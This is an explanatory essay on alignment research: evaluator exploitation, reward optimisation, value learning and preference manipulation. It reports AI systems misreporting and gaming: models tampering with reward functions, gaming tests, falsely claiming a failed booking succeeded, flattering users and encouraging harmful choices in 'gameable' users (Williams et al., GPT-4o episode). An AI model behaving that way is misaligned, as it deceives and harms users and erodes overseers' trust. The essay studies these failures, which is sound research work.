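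This problem can arise even if the agent doesn't tamper with anything. In one of Turner's examples, a plan's score is how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking for a while. The rating is hypothetical, so there doesn't have to be a living Einstein for the agent to manipulate. Observation-utility agents, which use their own utility function to evaluate imagined futures, have the same problem, because evaluating more futures exposes them to more of the function's mistakes.

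### How a wider search selects for mistakes

Suppose Ruth's robot can carry out a huge number of plans. The evaluator scores 999 in every thousand correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The rest are worth 0, but the evaluator scores them at 20. The robot draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, so it picks a misscored plan whenever it draws at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^n.

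| Plans considered | Chance of picking a mistake | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row. The robot does best when it searches about 31 plans, where the true worth of the plan it chooses averages 9.4. Searching more plans than that raises the chosen plan's score but lowers its true worth.

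This is a case of the **optimiser's curse**, in which the best-looking of many options tends to look better than it is. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) cite a known remedy: start with expectations about how good plans usually are, and discount scores that seem too high. A robot that knew no plan could be worth more than 10 would reject any plan scored at 20. But a wide search also finds plans that those expectations misjudge, such as bad plans that score just under 10.

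Sampling plans at random understates the danger, since an agent that understands its evaluator can search directly for the evaluator's mistakes. Turner and Baker describe three evaluators for an agent that is supposed to make diamonds, and give a plan that could fool each one.

- People with enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan will produce. Some plan contains a sequence of commands that impairs their thinking and makes them stop early and write down a huge number.
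- A formula counts the diamonds that a model predicts will exist in 100 years. The agent can pile up diamonds just for that date, or exploit an error in the model or the formula.
- The agent uses its own concept of a diamond. Some other object may activate that concept more strongly than any diamond does.

These evaluators resemble the simulated respondents, modelled worlds and present utility functions of the earlier proposals. Turner and Baker expect the same failure with simple goals, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, if a highly capable agent searches a large space of real-world plans. They infer that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values.

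Turner accepts that some evaluators are safe to search against. For example, an agent can't exploit an evaluator that gives 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. But like a utility function that rewards only one fixed policy, this evaluator is useful only to a designer who already knows the plan. Turner also expects little trouble when the agent has few actions to choose from. Turner claims that nobody knows how to build an agent that searches all real-world plans and picks one that people wanted but could not have specified.

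### Pleasing an evaluator and doing the job

Turner and Baker compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. Evaluation-child cares only about plans that his model of his mother would rate as hard-working and well-behaved, while value-child cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two children act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans involving the teacher get slightly higher ratings. Later he works out that if he draws certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother will give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a trick, because it wouldn't make him work harder.

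In evaluation-child's design, one part of the system looks for ways to fool the evaluator while another tries not to be fooled. Turner compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside, and would rather remove the conflict than strengthen the evaluator. He is about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against an equally capable agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more capable. These are personal estimates, but *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* supports the reasoning behind them. It argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper's output is its training signal, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output.

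Turner and Baker argue that evaluating a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to exploit it. They are replying to the common hope that, because evaluation is easier, the evaluator can stay ahead as both improve.

### Searching less hard

A designer could keep the evaluator and weaken the search. A **quantiliser**, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of some base distribution of plans. In the example above, all the mistakes are in the top 10% of plans, but they make up only 1% of that group. A robot that picks from this group gets an average true worth of about 9.4, however many plans there are. If it picks from the top 0.1%, every plan it can choose is a mistake.

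Turner and Baker object that designers don't know which base distribution or fraction to use. If almost every random plan that appears to produce many diamonds does so by fooling the evaluator, no fraction works. They raise a similar objection to accepting any plan that passes a threshold, because many plans that pass a high threshold may involve building a dangerous AI.

In an online debate about Turner's argument, a critic proposed a smoother rule. The agent chooses a history h with probability

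P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ_h′ exp(U(h′)/T),

where U is its utility function and T sets how strongly it favours high scores. With a very large T it chooses almost at random, and as T approaches 0 it always picks the top score. If one history in a thousand wrongly scores 20 and the rest are worth between 0 and 10, as before, the results are as follows.

| T | Chance of picking a mistake | Average worth when it avoids one | Average worth overall |
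|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 9.0 | 0.0 |

A random choice would be worth about 5, so the setting that avoids most mistakes also gives up much of the benefit of searching. The critic offered this rule as a realistic design that would still need a utility function without exploitable errors. A defender of Turner's view agreed, but saw this as a reason not to build such an agent. The defender also argued that a real agent can't use the rule directly, because it would have to score every history before choosing one. The critic answered that efficient shortcuts exist for some kinds of model.

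The defender preferred to change where the candidates come from. Suppose a program generates 10,000 natural-looking pictures of faces and keeps the five that a face detector scores highest. The defender bet that all five would still be faces. Some other images would fool the detector into giving higher scores, but the generator hardly ever produces them.

If a robot's usual ways of planning produce a mistaken plan once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, its chance of finding one among 10,000 plans falls from nearly 100% to about 1%. Among ten million plans, it would still almost certainly find one. The critic accepted that moderate selection from a good generator could be safe, but only if the robot considers too few plans to be likely to find a mistaken one.

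### Acting from habits that worked before

Turner's alternative relies on such a generator and on an agent that helps decide what to think about next. He describes a person's values as **shards**, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. Shards affect which plans the person thinks of and which ones they accept.

In Turner's description of value-child's day, the boy arrives at school and his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in his maths class. That conflicts with his wish to work hard, so he looks for the cause of the problem and then for a way to leave. He asks a friend about a homework question and walks off. He considers only a few options and never searches for the plan he would rate as the most hard-working imaginable.

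This agent can still make mistakes. A commenter suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration, which would kill him. Turner agreed that this could happen. One value can also lead an agent to misjudge what serves another, as when wanting a golden laptop leads it to argue that buying one would help the economy. Turner claims that value-child doesn't seek out errors in his own judgement and would want to avoid them if he could.

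An agent might acquire values like these from reward without valuing reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Turner doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents in general, because he thinks reward works by strengthening the computations that led to it.

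Suppose the robot gets 10 for sweeping and would get 1,000 for editing its reward program. In a simple method called REINFORCE, each training step changes the agent's settings by

α × R × (the direction that makes the action it just took more likely),

where R is the reward it received and α sets the size of the step. If the robot never edits the program, the 1,000 never enters this formula and has no effect on what it learns. If it does so once by accident, however, that step reinforces editing far more strongly than a step after sweeping reinforces sweeping.

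In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods like this one, which adjust an agent's choices directly without having it plan with a model of the world. Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for high reward, as AIXI's does. Critics reply that this exception covers the systems that matter most. A language model trained on human writing has already learned to imitate people who plan, so a capable enough model may be able to pursue reward deliberately.

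### Whether a capable planner finds the errors anyway

The critic who proposed the sampling rule doubted that good habits would keep an agent away from its own errors. Suppose a fake diamond, a "Liemond", is much easier to make than a real one, and the agent's values count both as diamonds. A reflective agent might refuse to think about anything that could manipulate it, but it would see making Liemonds as an efficient way to get what it values rather than as manipulation.

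Turner's defender answered that the agent would have no reason to think of Liemonds. It would ask its planner how to get diamonds, and it would study geology or visit jewellery shops because such steps led to diamonds in training. Those steps also lead to real diamonds. Only an agent that asked how to make its own value estimate as high as possible would look for ways to raise that estimate without getting real diamonds.

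The critic thought this underestimated a creative agent. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop to earn money can also think of printing counterfeit notes. Similarly, a person who values saving lives may decide to freeze people's heads so that computers can one day simulate their minds, although nothing like that shaped the value. If designers restrict the agent's thinking enough to prevent all such ideas, they also lose many useful ones.

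Training might also pass an evaluator's errors on to the agent's habits. In some methods, a second network estimates how good each situation is, and the agent learns from those estimates. The defender argued that these estimates can reinforce only what the agent did in situations it reached, so an agent that never made counterfeit money in training wouldn't have learned to pursue it. The critic responded with the example of a network that slightly overvalues blue diamonds. Training would push the agent towards blue diamonds, and if it later found a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting diamonds. The two sides disagree about how trained habits generalise to new situations, which calculations about search can't settle.

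Another commenter argued that Turner had compared the two designs unfairly, because the risk that evaluation-child fools his evaluator corresponds to the risk that value-child's mother instils the wrong value. Value-child might come to value difficult work, for example, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, if someone rewards an AI for a picture of a diamond because they think the diamond is real, the AI may learn to value pictures. The commenter added that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe by itself, since safety depends on how the agent came up with them.

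Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. If a strange value took over someone's decisions only when they saw a particular QR code, their life would probably turn out much the same. But if an agent searches all plans, an evaluator that badly misjudges just one of them can ruin everything. The commenter agreed that some imperfections are harmless, but said that those that change what the agent pursues are not. For example, an AI that values pretty, transparent rocks instead of diamonds may fill the universe with quartz.

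The commenter's reply shows that the value-child example describes a successful result without explaining how to produce one. Turner's argument still gives designers a reason to prefer value-child, because his mistakes don't become goals for him to pursue. But designers get that benefit only if they can tell the two children apart during training.

### The exchange with Demski

Demski and Turner disagreed about whether feedback can make that distinction. Turner rejected both the easy and the hard problem that Demski had described, because he thought they assumed that reward is or should be the agent's goal, and treated human judgement as a black box whose output the agent should raise. He argued that designers should instead ask which sequence of rewards would build good values into the agent. He was confident that skilful reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system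 on people's ratings, could do this.

Demski accepted that it isn't true by definition that reinforcement learners pursue reward, but argued that no feedback can penalise an agent for modelling the feedback process correctly. Suppose one robot has learned to clean floors, and another has learned to do whatever it predicts Ruth will rate highly. When Ruth rates the floor accurately, they get the same score. When she gives 10 to a floor with dirt hidden under the fridge, and 8 to a robot that took longer because it moved the fridge, the robot that predicts her ratings gets the 10. The robot that cares about the floor never scores higher than the other, provided they are equally competent.

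Demski also thought that designers need a theory of what they are trying to teach. Without one, they might train an AI on examples in which it leaves its reward circuitry alone, and not notice that they have done nothing to stop it from manipulating people.

Turner replied that timing matters. If an agent comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, then by the time it learns where reward comes from, it may already be earning its rewards by making diamonds. Training would then have little left to correct, and a new goal of pursuing reward might get almost no reinforcement. He acknowledged that this argument was not conclusive.

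Demski disagreed, with low confidence. On one theory of large neural networks, training changes a network so little that each example has nearly the same effect no matter when it is used. In effect, every possible way of thinking is present from the start, so teaching one first does little to protect it. Demski thought this more plausible for language models than for reinforcement learning, and agreed that it would be important to know whether designers can lock in good values early.

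Turner's last reply was that this argument proves too much. If an AI that cares about diamonds finds out about its training and sets its learning rate to zero before the next update, no later feedback can make it care about reward. He also denied that reinforcement learners choose between hypotheses about where their reward comes from. Reward strengthens whatever influences led to the rewarded action, whether or not they predict reward.

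The example shows that order can matter in principle, but it assumes that the AI already has the right goal and controls its own training. It doesn't help with the two robots if Ruth keeps rating them and making the same mistakes.

In a separate discussion, Demski suggested giving feedback on how a system reaches its answers as well as on the answers, which might favour the first robot over the second. Demski also wanted to teach a system early that its task is to learn human values, so that it would be easier to correct later. Turner saw the advantage, but was unsure whether such an unusual goal would be easier to teach than an ordinary one, such as wanting people to have plenty of resources and the freedom to use them.

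Turner had argued that agents are unlikely to make reward their main goal because they don't know about it early in training. He withdraws this argument in a later essay about the language models of 2025. These models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about seeking it that the later training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because the text may also include claims that smart AIs always seek reward.

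### Observations that would separate the two sides

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimiser, and has published conditions under which he would be wrong. When the system clearly has to choose between completing the task and getting more reward, it must choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Its developers must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so. It must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

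A stricter prediction is about the cause. The result refutes this prediction only if it also appears in a model trained on no text about AI, persists after stereotypes about misbehaving AIs are reliably removed, or is traced to reinforcement learning alone by a credible analysis.

By these standards, a model that passes a coding test by writing in the expected answers doesn't count as optimising for reward. Turner calls this specification gaming, because the model finds an unintended way to do the task without altering the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, but acknowledges that researchers can't yet reliably test for reward optimisation that doesn't involve tampering. Even when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", "higher reward" might just mean doing well.

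Demski could be right even if both of Turner's predictions hold, since a system can learn to exploit Ruth's mistakes without touching the reward signal. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and flawed ratings, telling one how the ratings work before training and the other halfway through. If both ended up exploiting the flaws equally often, that would support Demski's view that order matters little. If the second copy kept doing the intended task while training continued, that would support Turner.

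Researchers would need a different experiment to test the dispute about planning. They could plant rare errors in an agent's learned values, then give it more and more time to plan. Turner's defender would expect an agent that plans from habit to exploit few of these errors however long it thinks, while the critic would expect it to exploit more of them as it becomes more inventive.

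## Do people have values that exist before the question is put?

An experimenter must know which values are correct to plant errors in an agent's values. If a robot learns from Ruth, the correct values are supposed to be hers. This assumes that she has some, and that they don't depend on how the robot asks. Designs that treat answers as evidence rely on this assumption most heavily, because the answers have to be evidence of something.

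Much of the research on value alignment doesn't examine the assumption that people have values before they are asked about them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 well-cited papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They chose the papers by following citations to four influential works, mostly on training models from human feedback, so the result may not hold for more theoretical research.

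### Whether the robot only learns

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a robot doing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the formal assistance game, does more than learn what the person wants. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, held that if the person's values are fixed before the robot first acts, the robot only learns them. Armstrong and colleagues later called this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Armstrong answered Taylor that what people say about their values depends partly on what the agent does, and he thought most proposed methods of value learning failed to meet her condition.

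Another critic went further and argued that even a badly wrong model of people wouldn't lead to manipulation, as long as the robot used the same model to predict answers and to interpret them. If the robot assumes that anyone who claims to like death really does, it also predicts that it can't get someone who dislikes death to make that claim.

Armstrong replied with the case of a robot that assumes people are perfectly rational. If someone points a gun at a man and orders him to say he is blissfully happy, he will say it. Under a sensible model of people, he is lying, but this robot concludes that people enjoy being threatened. It doesn't believe that it can change anyone's values, but it may still threaten people, and to an observer that would look the same as manipulation.

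### The seductive question

Armstrong applied the same idea to Cake or Death. The agent can ask its question in dull words, which get the answer "cake", or in seductive words, which get the answer "death". If the person never makes mistakes, no simple utility function over cakes and deaths fits both answers. But a function over complete worlds can fit both, because a world includes the wording of the question. It counts cakes in worlds where the agent asked the dull question and deaths in worlds where it asked the seductive one.

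Suppose the agent can then bake one cake or cause three deaths. At least three explanations predict exactly the same answers.

| Explanation of the answers | Worth of asking dully and baking a cake | Worth of asking seductively and causing three deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The person's values depend on the wording | 1 | 3 |
| The person values cake, and the seductive wording misleads them | 1 | 0 |
| The person values death, and the dull wording misleads them | 0 | 3 |

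An agent that assumes people are rational accepts the explanation in the top row, so it asks the seductive question and kills three people. According to its model, the person's values never changed and always included a preference for death after seductive questions. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable, but this doesn't prevent the deaths.

A designer might try to rule out values that depend on the agent's own actions. But Armstrong points out that a spoken question is also a pattern of vibrations in the air, which a person could in principle care about. He thinks the agent has to know that people are irrational, recognise the two answers as an example of this, and find sound principles for asking questions.

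### Asking when the answer is already known

In another discussion, a commenter suggested that an agent should ask only the questions with the most informative answers. Armstrong objected that the agent might then look for a series of questions that ends with the person apparently asking to be lobotomised and drugged into permanent pleasure. The commenter replied that if the agent can predict the answer, asking has no value.

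For example, suppose the operation is worth 10 if the person wants it, −10 if they don't, and 0 if the agent leaves them alone. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that they want it, an honest answer is worth 5, because the agent can operate only if they say yes. At 1% or 99%, the answer is worth only 0.1, because it is unlikely to change what the agent does. So the agent asks mainly when it is unsure, which is when people would want it to. The commenter accepted that an agent that was 99% sure and wrong would be a disaster, but thought the remedy was better-calibrated beliefs.

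Armstrong answered that this works only if the agent asks because it needs information. If the designer has programmed a "yes" to count as an endorsement, the agent can gain by getting a "yes" it fully expects. The seductive question is a case like this. The agent already knows both answers, and it asks because, according to its model, the wording makes the deaths valuable.

### Telling values from mistakes

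The person's answers can't show which explanation in the table is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a **planner** p, which turns R into behaviour, including mistakes. A robot observes only the behaviour π = p(R). They assume the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

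The behaviour π rules out no reward function, because for any reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π, such as one that produces π whatever R is. A robot that has to act without further assumptions also risks doing very badly. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, and argue that some of the shortest programs give absurd explanations. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and always succeeds, which is the same reasoning that makes every policy maximise some utility function over histories. These explanations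 need little more than a description of the behaviour, while one that people would accept has to contain much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less.

Simplicity can't even distinguish a reward function from its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, so Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives, and both explain the call.

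Watching Alice in other games would help an ordinary observer, but only because the observer already assumes a lot about how people think. Looking inside her head might also help, if we could tell which brain processes represented "cards" and which represented "Bob's mood". Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, and infer that people share **normative assumptions**, which are assumptions about values and rationality that don't come from observation alone.

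Alice may still have values. The theorem implies only that a robot can't infer them from her behaviour without such assumptions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of behaviour, and how far a person may depart from the model before the robot's conclusions go wrong. They also think it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour.

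### Preferences that an agent can change

Alice's values stay the same throughout the hand, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) deals with people whose values can change. In its model, θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. The designer therefore has to choose which θ's reward function to use when evaluating each step.

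Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob (not the poker player), whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates a step of conspiracy theories at −100 before he is converted and at 100 afterwards. If each step is scored by his rating at the time, three steps are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the AI converts him. They also prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and conversion can't be reversed. If the converted person's long-run average reward is higher than any the AI could achieve without converting them, conversion is the best plan over a long enough period.

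Making the AI plan over shorter periods doesn't reliably help. Clickbait raises a user's reward immediately, and an AI that looks only one step ahead won't count the trust it loses later.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Carroll and colleagues use cases like these to compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

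| Definition | Whose ratings count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds people to views they would have outgrown, or pushes Derek into a life he hates |
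| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those views, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | The AI can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI offers clickbait, and is less capable |
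| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick the version, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version's, and none may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Several of these resemble designs discussed earlier. Initial reward is close to judging the future by the present utility function, and natural shifts are close to asking what people would have said if the agent had stayed switched off. One form of privileged reward is the answer an idealised respondent would give.

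The examples are tiny, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. They also show that we can't use the mathematics to choose between definitions. For example, a boy might dislike piano lessons now but love them after a year. His ratings could have the same structure as Bob's, yet many people would be glad if an AI encouraged him. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every version of the person and how each would change, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

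### Explaining and manipulating

A designer could try to let an AI change people's minds by explaining things to them, but not by manipulating them. The difference is hard to express formally. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a coin lying on a rock. An agent may visit it in an hour, and wants to know which side will be up an hour after that. The agent starts out thinking both sides are equally likely, and after a visit it expects the side it last saw. This looks like learning, but the agent is also free to turn the coin over during its visit, and the same probabilities describe that case. If the coin stands for Ruth's opinion and the visit for a conversation with her, the probabilities alone don't show whether the robot learned her opinion or set it.

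One approach defines manipulation by its method, without mentioning the person's values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes honest, rational persuasion from influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy.

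These definitions cover clear cases, such as lies, but not every case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's rationality. Guilt-tripping someone into a donation fits this idea, but peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass rationality. People also believe what others tell them without much conscious reasoning, and this is usually not manipulation.

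An AI can also steer people with true statements. Suppose Ruth would choose a quiet house if she first heard about her neighbour's migraines, and a spotless one if she first heard about germs. Both facts are true and relevant, but the robot has to start with one, and a ban on deception doesn't determine which.

Another test is whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. Armstrong objects that understanding is not neutral between values, because he thinks people who learn more tend to become more individualistic and less respectful of traditional practices. He mostly welcomes these changes but understands why people with different values would object. In *how much can value learning be disentangled*, he concludes that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but that extreme manipulation is different, so banning certain practices might help. A commenter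 replied that the failure of simple definitions is only weak evidence that no definition exists. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treats the search for a robust definition as unfinished.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a definition that does use the person's values. An AI overrides a person's reward function R when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour scores badly by R. Someone who already knows R can use this definition to tell an informative advertisement from a misleading one, but nobody else can. It also oddly implies that an AI counts as overriding people whenever it fails to correct their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it leaves out mental integrity and self-determination.

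They also show that an AI may override people because of a small doubt about whether their values are fixed. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that Ruth's values would stay the same through a course of propaganda, but sees a 1% chance that she would truly come to value whatever it taught her. Leaving her alone is worth 0.600. The propaganda would lower this to 0.599 if her values stayed the same, but it teaches a goal so easy that achieving it would be worth 1 if she came to value it. The robot values the propaganda at 0.99 × 0.599 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.603, so it goes ahead.

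### What happens when researchers ask again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable people's answers are by asking them which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the cases twice in every session and analysed the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent when the choice involved several trade-offs.

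Someone choosing at random would have departed from their most common answer slightly more than a third of the time, so most people came to the question with fairly stable preferences. But not all the changes were random. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were getting tired. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they acknowledge that it can't tell the two apart from choices alone.

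The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and had them compare pairs of routes. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in the intended direction, but the question about decision-making did not. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one pattern of answers significantly encouraged a different one.

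The experimenters supplied the scoring rules, so they could treat the shift as a change in how people expressed a fixed goal. Armstrong's seductive question is a harder case because nobody has supplied the person's values. The experiment shows that mild rewording can change answers, but it wasn't designed to test whether rewording changes what people care about.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people often form their preferences while answering, so asking is itself an intervention. They draw on decades of research in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, and ranked options differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. They want designers to govern how an AI influences people's preferences over time, so that the changes are coherent, endorsed on reflection and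 free of manipulation. This is a reasonable aim if preferences are as changeable as they say, but it requires a distinction between manipulation and legitimate influence that nobody has managed to define.

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), most current alignment methods either adopt one set of values as a permanent target or have a personalised assistant aim at whatever preferences it currently infers, and neither approach allows for changes in the user or in society.

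### Evidence that would help to settle it

The studies so far don't show whether a question's wording disturbs people's existing values or creates new ones. A better test would give two groups the same true information in opposite orders, with wordings that favour opposite answers. Each group would then see what the other had seen, have time to think, and answer a plainly worded question some weeks later. If the groups then gave similar answers, the first wording had probably only disturbed views that people already held or would have reached anyway. A lasting gap would suggest that the first wording had helped to create people's views. The gap would probably be smaller for murder than for how to rank kidney patients.

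Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means no such experiment could prove which answers were mistakes, but it could still show how much depends on the designer's assumptions. Where different ways of asking lead people to the same view, most sensible assumptions will lead to the same conclusion, and a robot can treat answers as evidence of something close to a fixed value.

Where different wordings of the question lead to different views, a designer can still satisfy Taylor's condition by choosing one wording and defining the correct goal as whatever Ruth would say in reply to it. But the designer's choice of wording then partly determines what counts as Ruth's values.

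## Do trained systems influence the feedback they learn from?

In the formal arguments, an agent manipulates people because its calculation ranks the manipulative action highest. Developers rarely give a language model such an explicit calculation. They train it on ratings, so that highly rated replies become more likely. But the model's replies also affect the ratings, so training could in principle teach it to influence its raters.

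Suppose a trained chatbot tells a worried user what they want to hear and gets a high rating. This could be planned manipulation, in which the model predicts the user's reaction and chooses its reply to get the rating. It could be a habit reinforced by training, in which the model gives agreeable replies because they earned high ratings before, without predicting any rating now. Or the feedback could simply be wrong, because the rater would have rewarded the wrong answer however the model presented it. These explanations can overlap, since faulty ratings can reinforce a habit.

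### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They used four kinds of conversation.

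| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a temptation, such as drugs | Support for giving in | Encourage the user |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
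| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

Every user in these experiments rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by mixing in users who rewarded good advice. They call the users who rewarded harmful replies "gameable". Background notes let the model distinguish the two groups, for example by describing gameable users as easily convinced by the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest ordinary advice. The result didn't depend on the notes calling gameable users gullible.

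Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with gameable users, and about 13% of such samples would include none. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

The therapy and political conversations end after one reply, so the model earns its rating by pleasing users as they already are. In the conversations about trying something harmful, the model's advice changes what the user does, which changes how the user later rates it. This is closer to the manipulation in the formal arguments. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they made this feedback unrealistic, since the harmful choice always turned out well. They didn't test real users, which would have been costly and ethically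 difficult, so their argument depends on whether at least a small minority of real people would give such ratings.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable half of users than the other half, and correlated this gap with model size. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap.

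| Environment | Correlation between size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice about trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

In the therapy conversations, safe replies could also earn high ratings, for instance through a better tone, and larger models tended to find them. In the other two environments, the models had to infer from a user's writing style what that user would reward. Further experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that these hidden cues, along with the role the model plays, help explain why larger models did worse in those environments. The models are small and old by current standards, so these correlations may not extend to the strongest systems.

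The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues selected the extremes from 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same message, which mainly strengthens behaviour the model already shows fairly often. They think this gives some protection to a model that starts out behaving well. That makes sense if training reinforces habits, because it can't reinforce a reply the model never gives.

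### Ratings from real people

A deployed system has shown a milder form of the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable replies. In trials, a small number of users liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it and began to withdraw it three days later.

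OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. A reinforced habit of agreeing is enough to explain the episode, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model planned to get better ratings.

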